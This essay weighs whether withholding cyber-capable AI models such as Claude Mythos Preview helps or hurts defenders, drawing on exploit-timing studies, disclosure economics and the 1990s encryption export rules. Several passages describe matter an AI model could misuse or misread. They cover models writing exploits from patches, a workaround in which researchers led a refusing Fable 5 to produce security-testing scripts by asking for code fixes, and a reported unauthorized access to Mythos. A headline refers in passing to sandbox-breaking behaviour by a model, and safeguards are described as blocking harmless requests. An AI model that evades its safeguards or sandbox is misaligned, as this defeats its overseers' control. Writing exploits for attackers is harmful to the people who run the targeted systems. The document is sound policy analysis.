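# Does delaying the release of cyber-capable AI models hurt defenders more than attackers?

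## What is being delayed, and for whom

A cyber-capable AI model can find software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. On April 7, 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave access to about fifty organizations that make or run important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for vetted defenders. Critics object that hostile governments will build or steal the same ability anyway, and that restricting access mostly keeps out people who would have used the model for repairs.

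Much of the disagreement is about when attackers and defenders each gain the capability, and how long they then need to exploit or fix a newly found flaw.

### One flaw, two paths

In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, added a feature that lets a computer tell a sender exactly which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender repeats only what is missing. The code keeps a list of the gaps. When an acknowledgement arrived, the code checked that the end of the acknowledged stretch was valid, but it didn't check the start. An attacker could therefore choose a start value about 2^31 away from the real one. Because the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around, two comparisons that should never both be true then came out true together. The system deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. An attacker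 could do this remotely and repeatedly to any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections.

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that nobody had reported in 27 years. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

At that moment the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker did not yet know about it and so had no fix. An attacker who finds a zero-day has fairly few steps to take. He writes an exploit (a program that triggers the flaw to his advantage), chooses targets, delivers the exploit and tries not to get caught. Defence depends on more people. Somebody must confirm that the report is real and tell the maintainers, who write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and ship it. Then every operator of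 the software has to install it. Absorption here means this whole defensive process, from the report of the flaw to the fix running on the machines that need it.

OpenBSD's developers repaired its flaw quickly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, used the system's public source history to date the repair, which adds a check on the start value, to March 25, thirteen days before Anthropic's announcement. But by April 7, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic's team had found. The team has contractors check its most serious reports by hand before sending them, and it withholds the details for up to 90 plus 45 days.

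Once a vendor releases a fix, the flaw becomes an N-day, meaning it is public but still open on every machine where the fix hasn't been installed. Attackers can also use the fix to find the flaw, by comparing the software before and after and working back from what changed. This technique, called patch diffing, used to be slow work for specialists. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft had issued the relevant patch.

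Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of that time remains. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with the public code changes and a build from before and after each fix, but no internet access. The model produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. The Firefox version containing that fix reached users 18 days after the fix appeared in Mozilla's public source code. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows but no source code, the model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet.

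These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own model, and the Firefox tests targeted the engine alone, not the full browser. A real campaign also needs targets and a means of delivery. Still, writing the exploit was the step that most depended on scarce experts, and for these flaws it took only hours.

The same model can serve defenders and attackers because their early steps are the same. In Anthropic's set-up, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and returns a bug report with a demonstration attack. Maintainers need that demonstration to reproduce the problem, but a criminal could use it as the starting point for a real attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model's ability to attack came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from specific training, and the same gains made it better at patching.

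The overlap is incomplete, though, which affects what a developer can hold back. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model already on public sale, was good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. It turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name this skill at building exploits as a primary reason for keeping Mythos Preview off the general market.

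### The Mythos Preview restriction

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

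Anthropic's stated reason for the delay was that it expected others to have similar models soon, including people with no interest in deploying them safely, and it wanted defenders to start work on the most important systems before then. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), the company predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and conceded that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need such tools eventually. Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to come out ahead in the end, but they worry about the transition.

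The restriction drew objections within days. Some analysts saw it as marketing, and some security experts and open-source developers argued that the world would be safer if every defender had the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Fortune). The security firm AISLE added that small, freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, but its researchers had shown those models the faulty passages of code, skipping the hard part of finding them among millions of lines. Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified.

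On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. As a safeguard, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks (and about biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model) and redirect them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

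On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level ability. A week later, it declared its safeguards robust enough. The most likely explanation is that the new safeguards were strong but imprecise. In Anthropic's tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but the company admitted that they also caught harmless requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has the fairest title. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) is right about the model, which went from a handful of organizations to the public in under three months, but the public did not get the cyber capabilities that had started the argument.

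It was still behind five months later. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), published on November 10, the public Fable 5.2 blocks both exploit generation and penetration testing (simulated attacks that companies commission against themselves). Access to the unrestricted version had widened in the meantime. Organizations can apply for it through a verification programme, and since August Anthropic has offered Mythos models inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws. Enterprise customers can use that product without verification.

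### Four things called delay

So "delay" covers several acts, and an argument about one of them may fail for another.

In a full hold, the developer keeps a finished model from everyone outside the company for a time. Mythos Preview seems to have gone through a short one, since Anthropic's staff were running it on open-source code in the weeks before April 7. The OpenBSD fix dates from those weeks. Some flaws can therefore be found and fixed during a full hold, but only as fast as the developer's own staff can look for them.

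Staged access gives the model to vetted defenders first and makes everyone else wait, whatever their intentions. Some people can still get around the restriction. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

A general release with safeguards delays one ability and releases the rest of the model. It hinders attackers only to the extent that the safeguards work, and it also hinders honest users whenever their work looks like an attack. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards for every kind of request), though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief initial testing.

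A government-ordered suspension takes a model away from people who already have it. In June 2026, a US export-control directive did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until Anthropic restored access. The developer does not choose when a suspension happens, and defenders may lose the tool halfway through a job.

Postponing a model's training is different from all of these. Until training is done, there is no model for the developer to give defenders or for thieves to steal. Finding that holding back a finished model helps or hurts therefore does not settle whether to train the next one.

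### Attackers and defenders

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers into six groups by motive. For questions of timing, attackers' resources matter more than their motives, and three classes based on resources are enough.

Well-resourced states have large teams, secret tools and networks built to hide where an attack came from. Some can train their own models or try to steal someone else's, so an American company's release date only partly determines when they get the ability. Organized criminals mostly want money, often through ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some groups are sizable and skilled, but labour limits them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that there are far more vulnerable companies than trained people to attack them, and cites earlier research in which turning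 a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Low-skilled attackers have had to rely on tools that others published. They may gain the most from a general release without safeguards, since Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

These classes overlap. Lohn notes that governments shelter and sometimes direct criminal gangs, and that state hackers moonlight for the gangs. Criminals may therefore later obtain anything a state acquires.

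Different defenders handle different parts of absorption. Large software makers such as Microsoft and Google write the fixes that everyone else depends on, and they can start using a new model at once. Well-staffed firms, such as big banks, maintain some of their own software and can install other people's fixes quickly. Volunteers maintain open-source code that much of the internet runs on, and many have no staff to sort incoming reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports before Mythos Preview appeared, and he found many of them really good.

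Trailing-edge organizations, as Murphy and Stone call them, run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. They are common. In a government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, told a conference in Washington that "we suck at patching." Cybersecurity Dive reported that he expected Google and its peers to cope, but worried about systems that are unsupported, are too old to fix or have nobody to install a patch.

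### The question

By how much does each kind of delay set back each class of attacker and defender, compared with immediate release? Immediate release here means putting the model on general sale, without cyber safeguards, on the day it is ready. The measure that ultimately matters is the defender's head start, which is the date an attacker gets a given cyber capability minus the date a defender gets it. This number is negative if the attacker gets the capability first.

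A delay affects each class of attacker and defender differently, as a hypothetical example shows. If a developer withholds a model from everyone for 180 days, a hostile state that can build an equivalent in 120 days is delayed by only 120. A software maker with no other source waits the full 180 days, so it gets the ability 60 days after the state. A criminal gang with no other source also waits 180 days, so the delay doesn't change the software maker's position relative to the gang. If the developer instead gives the software maker access on the first day, as Glasswing did for its partners, the software maker gets the ability 120 days before the state and 180 days before the gang.

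This sum leaves out when fixes reach trailing-edge organizations. A small hospital, for example, is unlikely to run Mythos on its own code, and its safety depends on when somebody installs the fix. A head start for its suppliers helps the hospital only if the fix is installed on its machines before an attack reaches them.

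## The case that holding models back disarms defenders

Many of those who object to holding models back work in computer security. Joshua Saxe gives the fullest version of their argument. He spent four years at Meta, where he founded the team that tested AI models for hacking ability, and has since co-founded Abundant Security, according to ChinaTalk's interview with him, *cyber apocalypse now*. Jaya Baloo, who makes her case in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, is chief operating officer and head of security at AISLE, the start-up that tested small models on Mythos Preview's findings. AISLE's business is repairing software flaws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects even to staged access, arguing that it picks winners and losers.

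In June 2026 a larger group made a similar case against the US government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that the signatories included executives and researchers at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The organizer was Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer and now chief product officer at Corridor, an AI security start-up. Most of these people have a commercial interest in wide access to strong models, but they also know how break-ins happen, so their premises deserve a close look.

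### The argument in five premises

1. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization, so a better model adds little to what they can do.
2. States that lack the model will build an equivalent, steal one, or adapt a model that anyone can download.
3. Serious attackers avoid AI services that watch and block their users, while lawful defenders depend on those services.
4. Defenders outnumber attackers, own the code under attack, and can check it before it ships.
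5. Good defensive tools come from many people experimenting, and that takes wide access.

If all five hold, keeping a model back hinders attackers little and defenders a great deal. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe therefore proposes selling the strongest closed models widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models (models that anyone can download, modify and run without monitoring), mainly because of the danger he sees in Chinese models running commands on Western servers. That concern is separate from the timing of releases.

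**Skilled attackers already get in.** Saxe's evidence is his own career. Whenever a company he worked for commissioned a penetration test, the testers reached their goals alarmingly often. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* he adds that most attackers get what they want through phishing, reused passwords and flaws that are already public. More newly discovered flaws would not help them much. (A reader replied that reported fraud losses had grown from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025.)

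This premise gives the argument less support than it seems to, because if most break-ins need no new flaw, a model that finds new flaws would not have prevented them. Saxe's own list of problems to fix urgently includes exposed administrator pages, missing second login steps, out-of-date software and accounts with too many privileges, none of which obviously calls for a model that writes exploits.

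It also covers only the best attackers. Saxe told ChinaTalk that second- and third-tier state programmes might gain more from AI than the leading ones, because they could use agents instead of spending a decade training people. He thought armed groups with no cyber programme might acquire one.

**States will find a substitute.** Saxe expects governments to train open-weight models, such as the Chinese GLM and Kimi, further for hacking, perhaps at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion. Baloo advises heads of security to assume their adversaries already have capable models.

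There is some support for this. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recounts that by April 30, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That result shows that one company could not keep the ability to itself, but not that a hostile state had it. The signatories of the June letter said Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind", though Lawfare, a national-security publication, noted that one of them, Kimi 2.5, came closer to its American rivals on structured tasks than on finding and exploiting flaws.

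R Street relies on AISLE's tests to claim that attackers already have parity. Those tests left out the search through the code, and they provide little evidence about exploit-writing, where Mythos Preview stood out. In Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos concedes that Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs and that it does really well at writing exploits.

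### If substitutes are good, who is missing out?

The June letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, states that Anthropic's models are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many signatories use other models for security work every day. It also states that taking the best capabilities away from defenders is dangerous, which is in tension with the first claim. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

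The two claims can both be true only if attackers get good substitutes sooner than defenders do. If both sides can switch to a model that is nearly as good, the restriction hurts neither much.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this condition into mathematics. His model compares restricted access with publishing a model's weights. Under restriction, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Release makes that chance 1. If the capability is worth q to the group, immediate release therefore raises the group's expected capability at time t by

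q × e^(−λt).

The faster a group finds substitutes, the less it gains from a release. Commey's baseline sets the yearly rate of finding them, λ, at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year without a release, 61% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. An immediate release would have added 0.39q for the adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders, so for these two groups the critics are right that delay hurts defenders more. But an opportunistic criminal with no other route has a λ near zero and gains almost all of q.

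Those rates are assumptions chosen to show how the model behaves. In Commey's wider simulations, each of the four release policies he compared performed best under some set of values. He also stresses that a delay that hurts defenders more than attackers does not by itself make release the better choice, since a society may still lose more from new attackers than it gains from new defenders.

Attackers plausibly have more ways to get capable models than defenders do. They can use stolen accounts or stolen weights, and Baloo notes that budgets and procurement rules rarely constrain them. Criminals are also willing to run Chinese models that a bank may not want on its own servers. But nobody in this debate has measured the difference, and the letter's signatories are defenders who say they have substitutes.

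### Monitored services and the defender's advantages

Saxe argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models because dedicated teams would catch and block them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that open-weight models let attackers move their AI use offline, where no one can oversee it. Some have done so. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. As the title indicates, though, the supply of such models may tighten.

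Other attackers use the monitored services anyway. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes operatives who used ChatGPT and Gemini to get and keep remote jobs at Western technology firms under false identities. Interview preparation and routine coding look like honest work, so they are much harder to catch than a request for an exploit. Still, the case shows that a hostile group will accept some monitoring when the tool is useful enough. Attackers' willingness to avoid monitored services depends on how far open models trail closed ones, so the release of a much better closed model might draw more of them in.

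The claim about defenders' natural advantages is better supported. R Street imagines a bank and an attacker with the same AI system. The bank can run it directly on its private source code, while the attacker has to work from outside. A software maker can also check a program before anyone else sees it. As an example, Saxe says Google found and fixed thousands of bugs, he thinks in its Chrome browser, apparently before attackers could use them.

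That advantage is greatest for new code at a well-staffed company. Fixes are slow to reach old code already installed on customers' machines. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that defenders must protect a vast number of systems while attackers need to succeed only once, and that new developments in AI may widen the gap. Saxe himself describes regional hospital networks whose security staff consists of an IT person and perhaps a colleague who has learned some security.

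In March 2026, a few weeks before Mythos Preview appeared, Saxe argued in a post titled "Dual-use AI security tools advantage attackers" that the best tools found flaws while defensive tools lagged behind. This is hard to reconcile with his later confidence unless wide access lets the defensive tools catch up.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that delay hurts defenders more than attackers. Defenders need more than a strong model, because someone still has to build the systems that make it do defensive work reliably. He expects those systems to come from junior engineers, hobbyists, graduate students and professors. An earlier generation of academics did the foundational work on fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until it breaks. This is a plausible account of how security tools develop. But a graduate student can build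 much of such a system around a slightly weaker model and swap in a better one later, so it's uncertain how much a few months' wait would set defenders back.

### The encryption wars

Saxe and Baloo both say that governments have made this mistake before. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Woodfield (2015) explains in *FREAK Attack* that US rules limited RSA keys to 512 bits in exported products that used SSL, the system that protected web traffic. RSA lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line, and its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. Officials thought 512-bit keys were strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break.

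U.S. export rules immediately left foreign users with weaker encryption, and Americans were later left with some of the same weakness. Web servers had to work with both domestic and exported browsers, so server software included the export-grade methods, and many operators left them on long after the government relaxed the rules.

In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which exploited the export-grade encryption that some websites still supported. When a browser opens a connection, it sends the website a list of the encryption methods it supports. An attacker positioned between them changes the list to request export-grade RSA. The site replies with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a flaw, even though they hadn't asked for one. The attacker then factors the key and can pose as the site. More than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable,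 according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

Factoring a key still took time and money. But the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Attack of the week* (2015) that Apache, a widely used web server, by default generated one export-grade key at startup and kept reusing it. An attacker could factor that key once and exploit it until the server restarted. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the National Security Agency.

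The Logjam attack followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker could force a similar downgrade in Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret. Many servers shared the same 512-bit prime number, so the researchers could do most of the calculation in advance and then break individual connections in real time. Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported the export-grade version.

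The people who discovered FREAK published working demonstrations with their report, which is available on Vulners, a database of software flaws. The demonstrations establish that a rule aimed at foreigners left a hole in the government's own websites more than a decade later, but they are not evidence that criminals used the attack.

### How far the precedent carries

Baloo says the encryption controls "primarily delayed defenders". The FREAK and Logjam attacks suggest a slightly different problem, that deliberately weakened products stay in use. The nearest parallel today is the split between Mythos 5 for vetted organizations and Fable 5 for everyone else. When Fable 5 passes a security question to a weaker model, the user may miss a flaw that was already in the code, but the restriction adds no new flaw. Anthropic can also lift the restriction centrally, whereas the export ciphers were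 installed on machines all over the world.

A larger difference is that an exploit-writing model can both repair a system and break into one, while encryption only protects its user. A foreign bank with strong encryption might deprive American spies of intelligence, but it could not use that encryption to break into an American bank. Besides showing that better protection is worth some lost surveillance, as critics of the 1990s rules had to, critics of today's restrictions have to show that the extra repairs outweigh the extra attacks.

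The analogy partly holds, because it is hard to weaken either technology for adversaries alone. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher whom Anthropic asked to assess the findings behind the June suspension, described the test in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues. The researchers then asked it to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris concluded that a developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing code. But by Stamos's account, the researchers did not get Fable 5 to search a huge codebase and build a full attack from what it found. A developer may be able to hold back that ability with less harm to defenders.

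Metasploit is a closer precedent because it is an attack tool. It is a toolkit of ready-made exploits that has been free to download since 2003, and both professional testers and criminals use it. Saxe says that people had the same fears about Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux (an operating system packed with hacking tools), and that the case for openness won each time because it was correct, but he offers no figures. These tools are still around, so openness did win the policy argument, but we can't compare the results with what would have happened if governments had restricted them. Metasploit's exploits also mostly target N-days, which a defender can often close by installing the fix, whereas Mythos Preview finds zero-days.

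A badly drafted export control has threatened defenders before, and governments were able to narrow it. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate export controls, added controls on systems for creating and operating "intrusion software". Researchers protested that the wording would cover ordinary work on vulnerabilities, and Baloo remembers having to explain that such work is defensive. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response but kept the controls.

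Despite her encryption example, Baloo also concedes that access controls "absolutely can slow proliferation, raise costs" and reduce the number of people able to turn new techniques into weapons quickly. She compares them to export controls on advanced hardware, which are imperfect but may buy time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, though sceptical of restrictions, accepts that a lack of expertise holds back the typical attacker, but denies that this matters for states and organized criminals, the groups that policy targets.

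### A full hold and staged access

Critics have a strong case against withholding a model from everyone for a long time, because a state with its own equivalent loses nothing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) grants that a closed model can reduce misuse, but warns that its defensive benefit may be narrow and depend on one company's private choices. The June suspension had a similar fault. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, and the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later (*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026).

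Staged access avoids much of this harm to defenders, because some of them have the model from the start. In Project Glasswing, defenders used the model to remove flaws before attackers exploited them, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). The researchers the model displaced turned to other code, so firms without access also got some of the benefit.

R Street's complaint still applies to everyone left off the list, because they cannot scan their own code with the best tool. Matthew Ferren, a former US defence official, goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* (2026). He wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. He is right only if hostile states would find substitutes sooner than the excluded defenders would, criminals and weaker states would gain less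 from a release than those defenders would, and the defenders would install the fixes they find. Saxe's long experience of successful break-ins is not direct evidence for any of these conditions. His claim that widespread experimentation produces the best defences rests on history, and he does not measure how much harm a few months' delay would do.

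## The case that defenders need time before a general release

Most people who favour holding a model back agree with the critics that others will soon match it, but they think the months until then are worth having. Anthropic gave that reason for restricting Mythos Preview, and Willison, who was not one of its chosen partners, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". He had noticed a change in open-source software, where Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or low quality until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Maintainers were therefore already struggling with reports from existing models, and the general release of a stronger one would have brought more.

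British ministers described a similar threat in a joint letter on April 15, eight days after Anthropic's announcement. According to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026), they warned that attacks were shifting away from a small pool of highly skilled criminals because new tools could reproduce those criminals' abilities. The ministers expected attackers to target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector". They urged boards to take charge of cyber risk, and firms to deal with outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. None of this work requires access to Mythos, so a small firm could use the time even during a full hold on its release. But the work takes months, and the government's own testers had found that the cyber capabilities of the best models were doubling about every four months.

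In May, Lee Klarich, chief technology officer of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, estimated that organizations had three to five months, or until between August and October, before AI-driven exploits became normal, according to R&D World. His team had tested both Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders. Around the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed a simulated takeover of a corporate network in six of ten attempts, up from three, while GPT-5.5 managed two. Klarich's estimate is an informed guess. As a Glasswing partner, Palo Alto had better information than most firms, but it also had a reason to sound urgent because it sells protection against such attacks.

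### Slow fixes and many attackers

Defenders need this time partly because they have to search far more thoroughly than attackers, who may need only one usable flaw. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, ran Mythos on more than fifty of its own repositories. Its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, reported that when his team simply told the model to look for flaws, one session covered only a fraction of a percent of a hundred-thousand-line codebase. Cloudflare had to build an eight-stage system around the model, which ran about fifty narrow searches in parallel and used a different model to try to disprove every finding.

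Repairs are also hard to rush. Bourzikas warned against trying to install a fix within two hours of a flaw becoming public. That leaves no time for regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something else, so the fix can introduce worse bugs than the ones it repairs. He prefers to divide networks so that a break-in at one point doesn't open the rest. That also takes time, though firms can start before they have the newest model.

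A general release without safeguards would also equip many attackers on the same day, and existing security companies and volunteer maintainers would have to deal with them all at once. If the capability spread gradually, defenders could study the first attacks and warn others before most criminals had it.

Supporters of delay can accept that a few states will get the capability anyway. A state that uses a secret software flaw risks revealing it, so it has reason to save the flaw for valuable targets, and other governments can threaten to retaliate. A ransomware gang earns more from every additional victim, and cheap access to a strong model would let many more gangs try. On this view, the capability is dangerous in the hands of three or four governments, but more dangerous if anyone can buy a subscription to it.

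The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a counterexample to the idea that states choose their targets carefully and keep their tools to themselves. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack, which spread indiscriminately and disrupted British hospitals. The attackers used an exploit that had reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency. But the leak caused harm by giving others a capability that one agency had kept secret, and delay is supposed to slow that kind of spread.

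### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of this problem when they find a flaw in software. Publishing the flaw immediately warns users but also alerts attackers. If researchers tell only the software's maker, the maker may put off the repair for years. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, allows a fixed period for a repair, commonly 90 days, and then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists.

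Arora, Telang and Xu studied the best length for that period in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a planner chooses the day T on which the flaw becomes public, and the software's maker chooses the day τ on which to ship a fix. A faster fix costs the maker more. Until day T, customers are at risk only from attackers who discover the flaw for themselves, but after it they are at risk from everyone. In simplified form, the maker minimizes

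C(τ) + s × L(τ, T),

where C is the cost of making the fix, L is the customers' expected loss, and s is the share of that loss that the maker bears, for example through lost sales. Society bears all of it, so the planner wants to minimize C + L. Because s is less than 1, a maker without a deadline usually takes longer than is good for society.

A hypothetical example shows why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited. Suppose a fix on day τ costs the maker 3,600/τ units. Customers lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is private and 10 a day once it is public, and the maker bears a quarter of their losses. Assume also that everyone installs the fix immediately.

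| Flaw becomes public | Maker ships the fix | Cost of the fix | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Day 38 | 95 | 379 | 474 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Never | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

Immediate publication of a flaw makes the software maker hurry, but it leaves customers exposed to every attacker for 38 days. Under permanent secrecy, the maker takes twice as long as it should to patch it. The 60-day deadline works because the maker's costs would jump if it missed the date. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer private period does not always produce a better patch.

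### What AI does to the private period

Coordinated disclosure works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw. If they do, secrecy mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. A flaw that only a withheld model can find is probably still unknown to most attackers, so the model's developer can report it privately with some confidence that they don't know about it. That confidence should fall as other developers build equally capable models. The developer can't be certain, though, because a spy agency that had found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, for example, would have had no reason to report it.

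The maker also has to finish the repair before somebody else finds the same flaw. AI helps programmers write fixes, but it also makes a second discovery more likely, especially if many people use similar models to search the same popular software. In the example above, if more frequent rediscovery raised customers' losses during the private period from 1 unit a day to 4, the best deadline would fall from 60 days to about 38. Better AI therefore strengthens the case for keeping individual flaws secret for less time, even though supporters of delayed release cite the same danger as a reason to hold back models.

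How quickly the supply of flaws runs out also matters. Daniel Stenberg reported that Mythos found one confirmed flaw, of low severity, in curl's 178,000 lines of code, fewer than earlier AI tools had found. Stenberg called the model's rollout "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", but his result also gives some support to giving defenders time. Curl's maintainers had already worked through the earlier tools' findings, and a much stronger model then found little. Curl is unusually well maintained, though, so the result may not carry over to an old hospital system.

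Finally, coordinated disclosure assumes that attackers need a while to work out a flaw from its patch. Mythos Preview has badly weakened that assumption by turning one Firefox fix into a working exploit in under an hour. Users are now at risk almost as soon as the maker ships a fix, because most haven't installed it yet. Delaying the release of such a model keeps many attackers from using it this way for a while. Shortening the 90-day disclosure deadline would not help here, because the exposure comes after the fix is out.

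A withheld model differs from a withheld flaw in two ways. First, a flaw no longer needs to be kept secret once it is repaired, but a model can keep finding flaws in the new code that programmers write. Second, disclosing a flaw gives the software's maker a date to work towards, while a withheld model may have no release date. In April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available and hoped to offer similar models once it had better safeguards, but it did not say when. In Arora, Telang and Xu's terms, an undated hold puts little pressure on anyone to finish repairs, though estimates such as Klarich's may have added some.

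### Time to build safeguards

A delay could help even if defenders fixed nothing in the meantime, provided the developer used the time to make its model harder to misuse. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Some launches were delayed because Anthropic had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

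Many reports, including Johnson's headline, confused this hold on general release with a separate delay to training. Constantin (2026) distinguishes the two in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of making its next generation of models, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft and to improve the models' alignment with human intentions. The training delay did not deprive defenders of a finished tool, though the hold on general release may have. The hold also addressed misuse other than hacking, such as biological weapons.

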